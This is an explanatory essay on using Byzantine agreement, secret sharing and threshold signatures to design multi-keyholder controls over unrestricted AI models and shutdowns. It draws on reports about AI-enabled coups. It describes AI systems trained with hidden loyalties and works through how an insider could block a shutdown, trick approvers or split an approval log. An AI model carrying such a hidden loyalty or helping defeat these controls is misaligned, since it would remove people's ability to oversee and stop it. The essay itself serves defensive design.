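# Byzantine fault tolerance and threshold cryptography as models of corruptible keyholders in AI safeguards

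## Why AI safeguards rely on keyholders, and what is being counted

A computer network is Byzantine fault tolerant if its honest machines keep reaching correct joint decisions even when a certain number of the others crash, send false messages or send conflicting messages to different machines. In threshold cryptography, several holders each have a share of a secret key, and a set number of them must cooperate to use the key. Researchers in both fields prove theorems showing that a system stays safe as long as an adversary controls no more than a stated number of its members.

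Some of the safeguards that researchers propose for advanced AI have the same structure, with people in place of machines. Several people must approve a certain dangerous action before anyone may take it with an AI system. A *keyholder* is a person whose approval, or whose share of a cryptographic key, counts towards permitting an action. A *usurper* is a person trying to gain illegitimate power, who may be an outsider or already a keyholder. The theorems give the exact number of people a usurper must win over, provided that human keyholders behave enough like the members the theorems describe.

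### Why usurpers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, explains why that number matters. Even a dictator relies on soldiers for force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, and their reluctance to carry out unethical or illegal orders has been one of the main limits on power throughout history. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. A leader might then openly command a workforce of AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The head of an AI company might have systems built with a hidden loyalty, which those systems pass on to later ones they help design, including some that the army eventually uses. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses human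 experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a leader who is dismantling the checks on his own office still needs helpers, and that this constrains him. Such a leader has to hold a coalition together by finding ideologies and justifications that supporters can rally behind, which makes a completely brazen power grab difficult. Soldiers who have already seized power face a similar limit. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because discontent had spread so widely through society. If the regime could have replaced the discontented with automated systems, it might have been able to ignore them.

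The argument applies to AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. The two routes that run through loyal AI also require governments or armies to deploy such systems widely, though not to automate everything. As Forethought points out, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the figure "very made up". The argument for safeguards rests only on the claim that AI could remove a check that people have long depended on but did not design, so it does not depend on that figure.

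### Putting the check back

If the check worked because many people could refuse, one remedy is to give the AI systems that replace them the same ability. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, takes this approach. It starts from the same history, in which power grabs needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens. Anthropic then asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

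A model's refusal of this kind depends on training, and a developer can make an *unrestricted model*, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Forethought calls these models "guardrail-free". *AI-enabled power grabs*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls them "helpful-only", describes them as following any instructions without limitations, and recommends that AI companies restrict internal access to them. A usurper with an unrestricted model no longer needs the help of many people, so the only people still in the way are those who control access to the model.

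Requiring several of those people to agree makes human cooperation necessary again at that one point. This is a much weaker check than the old one, because an army has thousands of members who might refuse and an approval rule has perhaps five or ten. With so few, an error of two or three in the count can determine whether defeating the rule takes a conspiracy or just one person and a friend.

Forethought proposes rules of this kind. It treats senior executives as the most serious threat because they may already have the permissions they need or be able to demand them. It therefore asks for security that holds against even the most senior insiders. It suggests either that staff access unrestricted models only through an interface that logs and monitors use, or that access require permission from more than one party. A more basic option is not to train such models at all, and a developer could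 instead adapt a model for one particular evaluation and perhaps delete it afterwards.

A permission rule that covers only models labelled unrestricted misses those that somebody makes unrestricted in the course of other work. Technical staff often fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further, and this can remove an ordinary model's refusals. Partly for this reason, Forethought extends the idea to AI research itself. Models might decline to help with sensitive research until several people have signed off, and projects that use a lot of computing power might need more signatures. Forethought also suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons take orders only after several people approve, with more approvals for larger changes of objective and perhaps a veto for a court.

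To guard against hidden loyalties, Forethought recommends that more than one person review all the code that goes into developing a model. It argues that a sophisticated loyalty, robust and hard to detect, may need very specific code, which a reviewer could notice. It acknowledges in a footnote that two people could conspire, one to write the code and the other to approve it. A usurper who writes the code needs one accomplice if one colleague must approve it, and two if two must. Forethought also recommends that separate teams write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn those rules into training data, and train the model. This should raise the number of accomplices needed, though by how much depends on who can see and change what. The proposals refer to several people or multiple parties without specifying how many.

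### A release rule with nine keyholders

An invented example makes the counting concrete. A developer keeps an unrestricted model locked away and releases it only if 5 of 9 keyholders approve. The nine are:

- three executives
- three security engineers, who all report to one of those executives
- two outside directors, who sit on the company's board but do not work for it
- one outside evaluator, who tests the company's models

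The usurper is the executive to whom the engineers report.

This is a *t-of-n threshold*, a rule under which any t of n keyholders can act together and any t−1 cannot. Here t is 5 and n is 9, so the usurper, who supplies one approval, needs four more from the other eight keyholders.

A *recruit* is a corrupted person, other than the usurper, who knowingly helps. The *recruit count* is the smallest number of recruits the usurper needs to carry out a given action. On paper, the release rule requires four recruits if the usurper holds a key, and five if the usurper is an outsider without one.

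The recruit count measures how many people must join, but it is a poor measure of how hard they are to find. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, and the usurper needs only one of those groups to agree. If the developer had appointed only five keyholders and required all of them to approve, the recruit count would still be four, but the usurper would have to persuade all four of the others and could not replace anyone who refused.

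### Corrupted parties and recruits

Cryptographers and computer scientists count *corrupted parties* rather than recruits. A corrupted party is a member of a system who does what the adversary wants, whether the adversary hacked, deceived, coerced or won them over. The usurper also holds a key, and so counts as one. Researchers prove a protocol's guarantees for up to a certain number of corrupted parties, called the *fault bound* and written f. In the example, four corrupted keyholders cannot release the model and five can, so f is 4 for the guarantee against improper release.

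That figure happens to equal the recruit count, so the two are easy to confuse. The fault bound is the largest number of corrupted keyholders, including the usurper, that the rule can withstand. The recruit count is the smallest number of accomplices the usurper needs, not counting the usurper. The two numbers differ once the usurper can obtain approvals by means other than persuasion.

| How the usurper obtains five approvals | Corrupted keyholders | Recruits |
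|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a key persuades five keyholders | 5 | 5 |
| The executive persuades four keyholders | 5 | 4 |
| The executive persuades one director and tells the three engineers that they are approving a routine test | 5 | 1 |
| The executive steals four keyholders' login details and approves in their names | 5 | 0 |

A cryptographer would treat all four rows as the same event, because in each the adversary controls five keys and the guarantee fails. This is useful for proving theorems, since a guarantee that holds against any four corrupted parties holds however the adversary corrupted them. But it hides how many keyholders the usurper must recruit, which matters most for a question about conspirators. If an action requires k corrupted keyholders, the usurper holds u of the keys (1 or 0), and the usurper can corrupt w other keyholders without their knowledge, then the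 usurper needs k − u − w recruits, or none if the result is negative. In the third row, k = 5, u = 1 and w = 3, so the usurper needs one recruit.

The threshold therefore gives an upper bound on the number of recruits needed to win the vote. The safeguard's designer wants a lower bound, which also requires a limit on w. The value of w depends on the company and its computers, and can't be determined from the voting rule alone.

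A coerced keyholder is a recruit only if they know what the approval is for. Someone who understands the purpose and approves under threat is a recruit, however unwilling, while someone who signs because a manager insists, with no idea of the purpose, is corrupted but not a recruit. A recruit also doesn't need to hold a key. An administrator who knowingly copies the model's files for the usurper is a recruit, but a count of approvals would miss them.

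The smaller number is preferable because, in the history that Anthropic describes, the old check worked when enough people saw that an action was clearly illegitimate and declined to take part. People can only refuse to join a plan, or tell others about it, if they know it exists. Davidson said on AXRP that if a company told its whole staff about a coup and asked them to keep quiet, the plan would backfire, because employees belong to the wider society and talk about notable things. An engineer who believes she has approved a routine test would not know there was anything to tell.

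### Permitting, blocking and misleading

So far, the usurper has wanted only the release of the model. A usurper may want other things from keyholders, and the same nine people can be a strong obstacle to one goal but hardly hinder another.

To *permit* an action, the usurper must collect enough approvals, and a keyholder who never answers the request counts as refusing.

To *block* an action, the usurper must stop other people from collecting enough approvals. This becomes the aim once the model is running and somebody wants to shut it down. Suppose the same nine keyholders control the shutdown. If all nine must approve it, the usurper can withhold one approval, so the recruit count is zero. If any one of them can order it alone, the usurper has to win over all eight of the others, or keep them from learning that there is anything to stop. Keyholders who do not respond now help the usurper.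 Forethought recommends a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons under human control, and the value of such a switch depends heavily on how many people must agree to press it. On AXRP, Davidson suggested separating control from shutdown, so that one company's AI system might control a military robot while another company's system could shut it down.

The remaining aim is to make different people believe that different instructions are in force. The executive might tell the engineers that the directors have approved the release, and the directors that the engineers have postponed it. The engineers then unlock the model in good faith, and the directors have no reason to object. No keyholder has agreed to help, and the usurper never had five genuine approvals. A *Byzantine fault* is arbitrary misbehaviour by a member of a system, and the most troublesome kind is telling different members different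 things. Requiring more approvals does not help much if each keyholder learns of the others' approvals from the usurper.

Coup plotters have long worked in a similar way. Davidson's account on AXRP draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to shape what each soldier expects the others to do. They capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. Or they gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait. Some commanders had agreed beforehand and others had been ambiguous, but each now sees that nobody objects. Davidson thought that a tenth of an army could prevail this way even if two thirds of it preferred the existing government, as long as those two thirds did not know that they shared this preference.

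In that room, people took silence as consent. The release rule counts it as refusal, which helps the defenders only if the people who unlock the model can check for themselves what the other keyholders have signed.

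## Counting who can unlock or block: secret sharing and threshold signatures

If ordinary software counts the approvals under a release rule, whoever administers the software can lower the threshold or add a fake approval. Cryptography can remove the need for a counter. The developer encrypts the unrestricted model's files, so that nobody can run the model without a secret key, and divides the key among the keyholders. This uses *secret sharing*, which splits a secret so that authorised groups can rebuild it and all other groups learn nothing about it.

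### Hiding a secret in a curve

Cutting the key into pieces doesn't achieve this. If nine keyholders each held a ninth of the digits, all nine would have to take part, and any eight would have most of the key and could guess the rest.

Physical locks can enforce a threshold rule, but they require an impractical number of locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when six or more of them are present. For every group of five, there must be at least one lock that none of them can open. Two different groups of five cannot be blocked by the same lock, because together they have at least six members, and any six must be able to open every lock. The scientists therefore need a lock for every possible group of five, which makes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. The 5-of-9 release rule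 would take 126 locks, with 70 keys for each person.

Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so a parabola can hide a secret that takes three people to recover. The person or machine that makes the shares is called the *dealer*. The dealer sets the secret as the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each keyholder one other point on the curve. For a threshold of t, the dealer uses a polynomial whose highest power of x is t−1.

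Suppose the secret is 9 and any three of five keyholders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and forms the polynomial 9 + 4x + 2x². All arithmetic is modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17.

| Keyholder (x) | 9 + 4x + 2x² | Share (remainder modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 8 |
| 3 | 39 | 5 |
| 4 | 57 | 6 |
| 5 | 79 | 11 |

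To rebuild the secret, three keyholders multiply their shares by fixed weights and add the results. The weights depend only on which keyholders take part. Keyholder i's weight is the product of j/(j−i) over the other participants j. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 have the weights 3, −3 and 1, so they compute 3×15 − 3×8 + 1×5 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17. Keyholders 2, 3 and 4 have the weights 6, −8 and 3, and they also get 9 modulo 17, from 6×8 − 8×5 + 3×6 = 26.

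Now suppose only keyholders 1 and 2 conspire, with shares 15 and 8. For any secret they try, they find exactly one polynomial that matches it and passes through both their points.

| Candidate secret | Polynomial that fits shares 15 and 8 | Share that keyholder 3 would then have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 9x + 6x² | 13 |
| 1 | 1 + 16x + 15x² | 14 |
| 5 | 5 + 10x + 0x² | 1 |
| 9 | 9 + 4x + 2x² | 5 |
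| 16 | 16 + 2x + 14x² | 12 |

The other twelve candidates fit just as well. Because the dealer chose the two extra numbers at random from 0 to 16, all 17 polynomials are equally likely, and the conspirators know no more about the secret than before they met. Zero has to be one of the possible choices, because if the dealer had refused to use 0 for the x² term, the pair could have ruled out 5 as the secret.

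Shamir proved that, for any threshold t, t−1 shares leave every possible secret as likely as it was before. This holds however much computing power the adversary has, because the shares don't contain the missing information. The proof covers only the shares, not the files encrypted with the key. If the key had only 17 possible values, a usurper could try them all on the encrypted files. Real keys have too many possible values for any actual computer to try, but this security is weaker than that of the shares because it depends on the limits of the adversary's computing power.

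Shamir also noted that in a company that requires three executives to sign each cheque, a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices to forge one. In general, a usurper who holds a share has a recruit count of t−1, provided that the key can be recovered only from the shares and that the usurper cannot obtain anyone's share without that person's knowledge.

### Using a key without assembling it

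Shamir imagined that the executives would insert magnetic cards into a signing device. The device would rebuild the company's key from three cards, sign the cheque and destroy its copy of the key. It would store no secrets between uses, so the company would not need to protect it from inspection, but would need to protect it from tampering. Someone who altered the device to keep a copy would have the whole key after the next legitimate signing and could then sign cheques without accomplices.

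A keyholder can do something similar by lying. Suppose keyholders 1, 2 and 3 meet for a legitimate purpose and read out their shares, and keyholder 3, who speaks last, says 6 instead of 5. The group computes 3×15 − 3×8 + 6 = 27, which reduces to 10, and finds that the key doesn't work. Keyholder 3 has heard the other two shares and can compute the real key using the true value, while the others don't have the key and may mistake the failure for a typing error.

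Both attacks depend on the shares being combined to rebuild the key. A *threshold signature* lets t of n keyholders sign a message without assembling the key. An ordinary digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a threshold signature, each keyholder uses a share to compute a partial signature, and somebody combines the partial signatures.

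The weights from Shamir's scheme make this possible. Suppose signing a message means multiplying it by the secret key, 9. If the message is 2, the correct signature is 9×2 = 18, or 1 modulo 17. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 each multiply the message by their own share and announce 13, 16 and 10. Applying the usual weights gives 3×13 − 3×16 + 10 = 1. They get the correct signature without anyone computing the key. This would be worthless as a real signature, because anyone could divide by 2 and recover the key. Many real schemes put the multiplication in an exponent, with numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to undo it.

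Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the general idea as running a cryptographic algorithm jointly without combining the key "in any single place". They point out that in an ordinary system, the one party with access to the key is a point of failure for secrecy, correctness and availability. When the algorithm is run jointly, the recruit count stays at five instead of dropping to one, because there is no moment when one person could take the whole key.

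It also matters whether the keyholders rebuild a decryption key or sign an order. Once they have rebuilt the key and unlocked a model's files, anyone with a copy of those files can run the model indefinitely. A signature covers only one message, such as an order to run a certain model on certain machines until Friday. Five people who approve that order in good faith haven't approved any other. This protection depends on the machines running the model only with a valid signature, and the people who control the machines may not be among the nine keyholders.

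### Dealers who cheat

In Shamir's scheme the dealer knows the secret, so a dealer who keeps a copy can unlock the model without recruiting any keyholders, whatever the threshold.

A dealer can also hand out inconsistent shares. Suppose keyholder 4 receives 7 instead of 6. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 still recover 9, but keyholders 2, 3 and 4 get 6×8 − 8×5 + 3×7 = 29, which is 12 modulo 17. Whether the keyholders recover the right key now depends on which of them combine their shares. If the key controls a shutdown, a dealer who wants the shutdown to fail can give everyone random numbers, and the keyholders won't find out until they try to use the key in an emergency. Rebuilding the key in advance would test the shares, but it would also expose the key.

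*Verifiable secret sharing* lets them check the shares without rebuilding anything. In the version due to the cryptographer Paul Feldman, the dealer publishes a disguised form of the polynomial. The example needs a number whose powers repeat every 17 steps, and 8 has this property modulo 103. The dealer raises 8 to the power of each number in the polynomial 9 + 4x + 2x² and publishes the remainders modulo 103:

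- 8⁹ leaves 76
- 8⁴ leaves 79
- 8² leaves 64

Keyholder 4 then checks its share with two calculations. Raising 8 to the power of the correct share, 6, leaves 9. Combining the published numbers as 76 × 79⁴ × 64¹⁶ also leaves 9, because multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents, and the sum here is the polynomial's value at x = 4. A false share of 7 would leave 72, so keyholder 4 would know at once that the dealer had cheated.

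With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 76 to the secret. Real systems use numbers for which nobody knows how to do that, so the secrecy of Feldman's version, unlike that of Shamir's, depends on limits to computing power. A version by Torben Pedersen adds a second random polynomial. Bacho, Collins and colleagues explain in *Network-Agnostic Security Comes (Almost) for Free in DKG and MPC* that this makes the published values hide the secret unconditionally. But a dealer with unlimited computing power could then pass off false shares as good ones.

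Checking against the same published numbers also exposes a keyholder who announces a false share during rebuilding, as keyholder 3 did. But the check fails if the dealer can show different numbers to different people, because each keyholder's calculation might then pass even though the shares don't match.

Verification does nothing about a dealer who deals honestly and keeps a copy. The remedy is to have no single dealer. In *distributed key generation*, every keyholder deals a random secret of their own, and the key is the sum of these secrets. Bacho and Collins's group describe one well-known protocol, which goes roughly like this:

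1. Each party shares a random secret with all the others, using Pedersen's method.
2. A party that receives a wrong share, or none, complains publicly.
3. The parties agree on which of them dealt properly and ignore the rest.
4. Each party adds up the shares it received from those that remain. The total is its share of the final key.

If three parties contribute 4, 11 and 11, the key is their sum modulo 17, which is 9. Someone who knows only two of the contributions knows nothing about the key. One honest contribution is therefore enough to keep the key secret from the other dealers, as long as fewer than t parties pool their shares.

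In a simpler protocol that uses Feldman's method throughout, an adversary can wait to see the other parties' public values and then choose which corrupted parties get themselves excluded. This biases the resulting public key, although Bacho and colleagues note that a biased key can still be good enough for threshold signatures.

Many protocols work when fewer than half of the parties are corrupted, provided that messages arrive within a known time. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the limit falls to fewer than a third. With nine keyholders, such protocols tolerate four corrupted parties in the first case and two in the second. These limits apply to protocols that guarantee a usable key at the end. A protocol that may stop before finishing can keep the key secret against more corrupted parties.

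### Where the standards stand

NIST does not yet have a standard for threshold schemes. It published its first report on them in 2019. In January 2026, after two public drafts, it issued Brandão and Peralta's call for teams of cryptographers to submit specifications, open-source code and performance tests, which it will use to develop recommendations. Teams had to preview their plans first, and NIST lists 60 written previews over three rounds, the last of which ended in October 2026. The previews include several threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. Complete submissions were originally due on 19 October, but NIST later put off confirming the deadlines until after the previews. NIST's first report on the submissions was due in about 2027.

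Threshold signatures in the call's main signing category must pass the same check as ordinary ones. A developer could therefore have nine keyholders share control of a machine that was built to accept one keyholder's signature. But the signature need not show which five people signed, so the developer has to record that separately.

The security proofs that the call requires may also assume an adversary unlike a usurper. They must cover corrupted parties that break the protocol's rules, but they may assume that the adversary chose whom to corrupt before the protocol started. An *adaptive* adversary chooses as events unfold, as a usurper does when sounding out one colleague before deciding whether to approach the next. Brandão and Peralta strongly prefer a proof of security against adaptive adversaries but accept a reasoned technical argument. In the call's example of what can go wrong, a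 protocol gives all its power to a small, unpredictable group and then announces its members. A developer would make the same mistake by drawing three approvers at random from nine and circulating their names before the vote. The usurper would then need to win over only those three.

### Two counts that always add up to n + 1

Under a t-of-n threshold, a usurper needs t corrupted keyholders to unlock something. To block it, the usurper needs at least n − t + 1 keyholders to refuse, which leaves at most t − 1, too few to meet the threshold.

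*Collusion-Resistant Worker Set Selection for Transparent and Verifiable Voting* (Bettinger, Barbero and Hasan, 2022) states the same two conditions for an electronic referendum in which some voters' devices tally the secret-shared votes. Fewer than t colluding devices learn nothing about a secret, and up to n − t devices can stop responding without preventing the others from recovering it.

The two counts add up to t + (n − t + 1) = n + 1, which does not depend on t. If t rises by one, unlocking takes one more person and blocking takes one fewer, so the only way to make both harder is to add keyholders.

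With nine keyholders, the number needed to unlock and the number needed to block always add up to ten. The table counts recruits for the executive in the release rule, who holds a key and has to persuade everyone else.

| Threshold | Corrupted keyholders to unlock | Corrupted keyholders to block | Recruits to unlock | Recruits to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

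Shamir recommended the balanced design, in which n = 2t − 1. If any five of nine shares are enough to recover the key, the owners can still recover it after accidents destroy four shares, and thieves who copy four of the remaining five cannot.

If the executive again tells the three engineers that the release is a routine test, the executive needs one recruit to unlock under 5 of 9 and three under 7 of 9. Blocking is easier because the engineers don't have to sign anything. The executive can send them to a conference without network access. If the executive also doesn't sign, four signatures are missing, which is more than enough to block under 7 of 9. Under 5 of 9, the executive would need one recruit to block.

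Blocking a release usually just delays an experiment, but blocking a shutdown keeps the model running. The developer can set different thresholds for release and shutdown by creating two keys, one that requires 7 of the 9 keyholders for release and one that requires perhaps 2 of the 9 for shutdown. Blocking a shutdown would then take eight corrupted keyholders. An executive who can keep all three engineers out of reach would need four recruits. But any two keyholders could switch off the model for bad reasons.

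### An election that nobody could count

When decryption requires every keyholder, one of them can block it by accident. This happened in 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which held its annual election with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result took all three. According to IACR (2025), the aim was that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee then irretrievably lost a private key. The election's public page showed that the other two had uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the result could never be recovered without the third. The association declared the election void and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December.

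Under a 3-of-3 rule, all three trustees must take part to unlock the result, so any one of them can block it. The association called the loss an honest mistake, but in any election under this rule, a single trustee could also destroy the result on purpose.

IACR responded by adopting a 2-of-3 threshold and a written procedure for trustees. Unlocking now takes two people instead of three, and blocking takes two instead of one. The two numbers still add up to four, so making blocking harder also made unlocking easier. A trustee who wants to read the votes now needs to recruit one other trustee instead of two.

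Accidental lockout is much less likely when the group can act without all its keyholders. Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing their key before anyone needs it. The chance of lockout is then about 14% under 3 of 3 and 0.7% under 2 of 3. For nine keyholders, it is about 37% under 9 of 9, 0.8% under 7 of 9, and one in 30,000 under 5 of 9. These figures assume that people lose their keys independently. If all nine keep their shares on the same model of security token, one manufacturing fault could destroy enough shares to lock the group out under any of these rules.

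## Counting when keyholders may lie: Byzantine agreement

A threshold signature proves that enough keyholders signed an order, but it doesn't rule out that some of them also signed a conflicting one. Suppose the nine keyholders under the release rule are choosing a new outside evaluator, and a new list of keyholders becomes official once five of them sign it. The executive sends four colleagues a list with one candidate and the other four a list with a different candidate. The colleagues sign the list they receive in good faith and the executive signs both, so each list has five valid signatures even though only the executive was dishonest. Some of the company's machines may then load one list and some the other, and the signatures provide no way to choose between them.

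The same trick works on a log of past approvals or an order to shut a model down. Preventing it requires *Byzantine agreement*, in which all the honest members of a group settle on the same record even if corrupted members tell different people different things.

### Three generals and a traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagined generals who are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and any one of the three may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. The messages are oral, so a lieutenant who passes on an order can misreport it.

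Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 then reports that the commander said to retreat. Two situations would produce exactly these messages:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying.
- The commander is a traitor who gave the lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

In the first situation Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two situations apart, so he must also attack in the second. By the same reasoning Lieutenant 2, who received an order to retreat, must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, so no procedure works for three generals if one may be a traitor. *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on the computer science blog Decentralized Thoughts, explains informally that when two parties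 accuse each other without proof, the third cannot decide whom to trust.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, and each then follows the majority of the three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions, which form a majority. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they get the same three versions and make the same decision.

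The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let nine generals cope with three traitors. Three generals could then use it by playing three parts each. One traitor among them would control only three parts, so the three generals could cope with one traitor. Since they can't, no such procedure exists. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f corrupted ones, and Lamport and colleagues gave a procedure that works with exactly that many.

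Lamport, Shostak and Pease also warned readers to distrust informal arguments like the one about the lieutenants, even though its conclusion is correct. They knew of no area of mathematics or computer science in which informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors than in the study of these algorithms. The warning also applies to a company that designs its own procedure for circulating approvals.

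### What signatures and deadlines change

If the generals sign their orders, and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, the lieutenants no longer have to trust each other's reports of what the commander ordered. They exchange the signed orders they received. If the commander signed both "attack" and "retreat", the two orders prove treachery, and both lieutenants follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating. With more rounds of signing and forwarding, this works for any number of traitors.

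But the lieutenants also have to know when to stop waiting for another signed order. Lamport and colleagues therefore assumed that messages arrive within a known maximum delay and that clocks roughly agree.

The signed procedure spreads one commander's order. It tolerates fewer traitors when each member starts with their own view and any view the honest members share must prevail. Suppose five of ten members honestly believe that a shutdown order is in force, and the five corrupted members behave like honest people who believe the opposite. Nobody could tell which five were honest. The honest members must therefore be a majority, so a group of ten can tolerate at most four corrupted members.

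Without a known deadline, signatures do not improve on the original bound. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), proved that the group again needs 3f + 1 members if messages can be late by an unknown amount. Decentralized Thoughts explains the proof in *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019), and its argument is easy to follow with nine members, three of them corrupted:

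1. Members 1, 2 and 3 believe that the instruction is "shut down". Members 7, 8 and 9 believe that it is "keep running". The adversary delays all messages between these two groups.
2. The corrupted members, 4, 5 and 6, tell the first group "shut down". The first group hears nothing from members 7, 8 and 9, who might have crashed. A procedure that tolerates three faulty members has to work without them, so the first group decides to shut down.
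3. The corrupted members tell the last group "keep running". By the same reasoning, that group decides to keep running.

The corrupted members forged nothing. They signed two contradictory statements, and the honest groups could not compare them in time.

| What the members can rely on | Members needed to tolerate f corrupted | Most that ten members can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A known deadline, no signatures | 3f + 1 | 3 |
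| A known deadline and signatures, to spread one member's order | f + 2 | 8 |
| A known deadline and signatures, to settle on the honest members' shared view | 2f + 1 | 4 |
| No known deadline, with or without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3 |

A protocol generally can't combine the tolerance in the third row when messages arrive on time with the tolerance in the last row when they don't. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) gives the exact limit. With signatures, a protocol can tolerate s corrupted members when messages are on time and a when they aren't only if a + 2s is less than n. A group of ten that tolerates four corrupted members when messages are on time can tolerate only one when they are late. If it settles for three when they are on time, it can also tolerate three when they are late.

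Three in both is probably the better choice for people, who travel, sleep and lose their phones. A usurper could also exploit a deadline. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) points out that if a system relies on deadlines, an attacker can delay honest members' messages until the others conclude that they are faulty and exclude them. This is generally easier than taking control of an honest member. An executive who controls the company's messaging system might do it without recruiting anyone.

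### Ten record-keepers

Suppose ten record-keepers maintain the official log of who the keyholders are and which orders are in force. The machines that run the model act on an entry only if a *quorum* (a set of record-keepers large enough to make a decision binding) has signed it. Let n be the number of record-keepers, q the size of a quorum and f the log's fault bound.

The log must keep working if f record-keepers refuse to sign, so q can be at most n − f. Any two quorums must also share at least one honest member, who will refuse to sign two conflicting entries. Two quorums have at least 2q − n members in common, and up to f of those might be corrupted, so 2q − n must be at least f + 1. Substituting the largest possible quorum, q = n − f, gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1, which is the same bound as for the generals.

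With ten record-keepers and f = 3, a quorum is seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four people, and at least one of the four is honest.

The log can withstand at most three corrupted record-keepers. Four can block every new entry by refusing to sign, because the remaining six are one short of the required seven. They can also show one entry to three of the honest record-keepers and a conflicting entry to the other three, then sign both, so that each entry has seven signatures. If they also control message delivery, they can keep the two groups of three from comparing entries until machines have acted on both. Seven corrupted record-keepers can decide what the log contains, because they form a quorum by themselves.

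The designer can change the size of the quorum:

| Quorum out of ten | Corrupted members to block | Corrupted members to get conflicting entries signed | Corrupted members to dictate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

As with a threshold key, each extra signature required reduces the number of people needed to block an entry by one, but it raises the number of corrupted members needed to create conflicting entries by two. In the example with two candidates, the quorum was five out of nine, so a conflict required 2×5 − 9 = 1 corrupted member, and the executive was enough. If the keyholders had required seven signatures, a conflict would have required five corrupted members.

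A usurper who is one of the ten record-keepers needs three recruits to block a quorum of seven or to split the log, and six to dictate it. Splitting the log takes fewer recruits than dictating it because honest record-keepers, who follow every rule and sign only one entry each, supply the missing signatures.

### How Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance reaches a decision

The quorum rule prevents conflicting entries, but the record-keepers might never reach seven signatures if each signs whichever entry arrives first. They need a procedure for settling on one. Castro and Liskov designed theirs, usually called PBFT, for computers on an ordinary network, where messages can arrive late, out of order or not at all. With ten members, it works roughly like this:

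1. Somebody sends a request to the member who is currently the leader.
2. The leader gives the request a number and sends it to the other nine members.
3. Each member who accepts it tells all the others which request the leader sent under that number. A member is *prepared* when seven of the ten, including the leader, have named the same request.
4. Each prepared member announces this to the others. Once a member has seven such announcements, counting its own, it carries out the request.
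5. The person who made the request accepts the result when four members report the same one.

Step 3 protects against a leader who sends different requests under the same number. Each request would need support from seven members, but any two such groups would share an honest member, who supports only one request per number.

Step 4 protects the decision if the leader changes. When a leader stalls, the members' timers run out and the next member in a fixed order takes over. The new leader has to present signed reports from seven members about what they had prepared. By the time any honest member carries out a request, at least four honest members have prepared it. Any seven of the ten members include at least one of those four, so the new leader can't leave the request out.

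Three corrupted members can't force out an honest leader, because a change takes at least four members. They also can't hold the leadership for more than three turns in a row. Long delays can stop PBFT from deciding, but they can't make honest members accept conflicting decisions as long as at most three members are corrupted.

Step 5 can fail if a fourth member is corrupted, because the four can all report the same false result and whoever asked will believe it. If the machines that run the model consult the log by asking its members, four corrupted members can control what the machines are told. If the machines instead check for seven signatures on the entry itself, it takes seven corrupted members to mislead them in this way.

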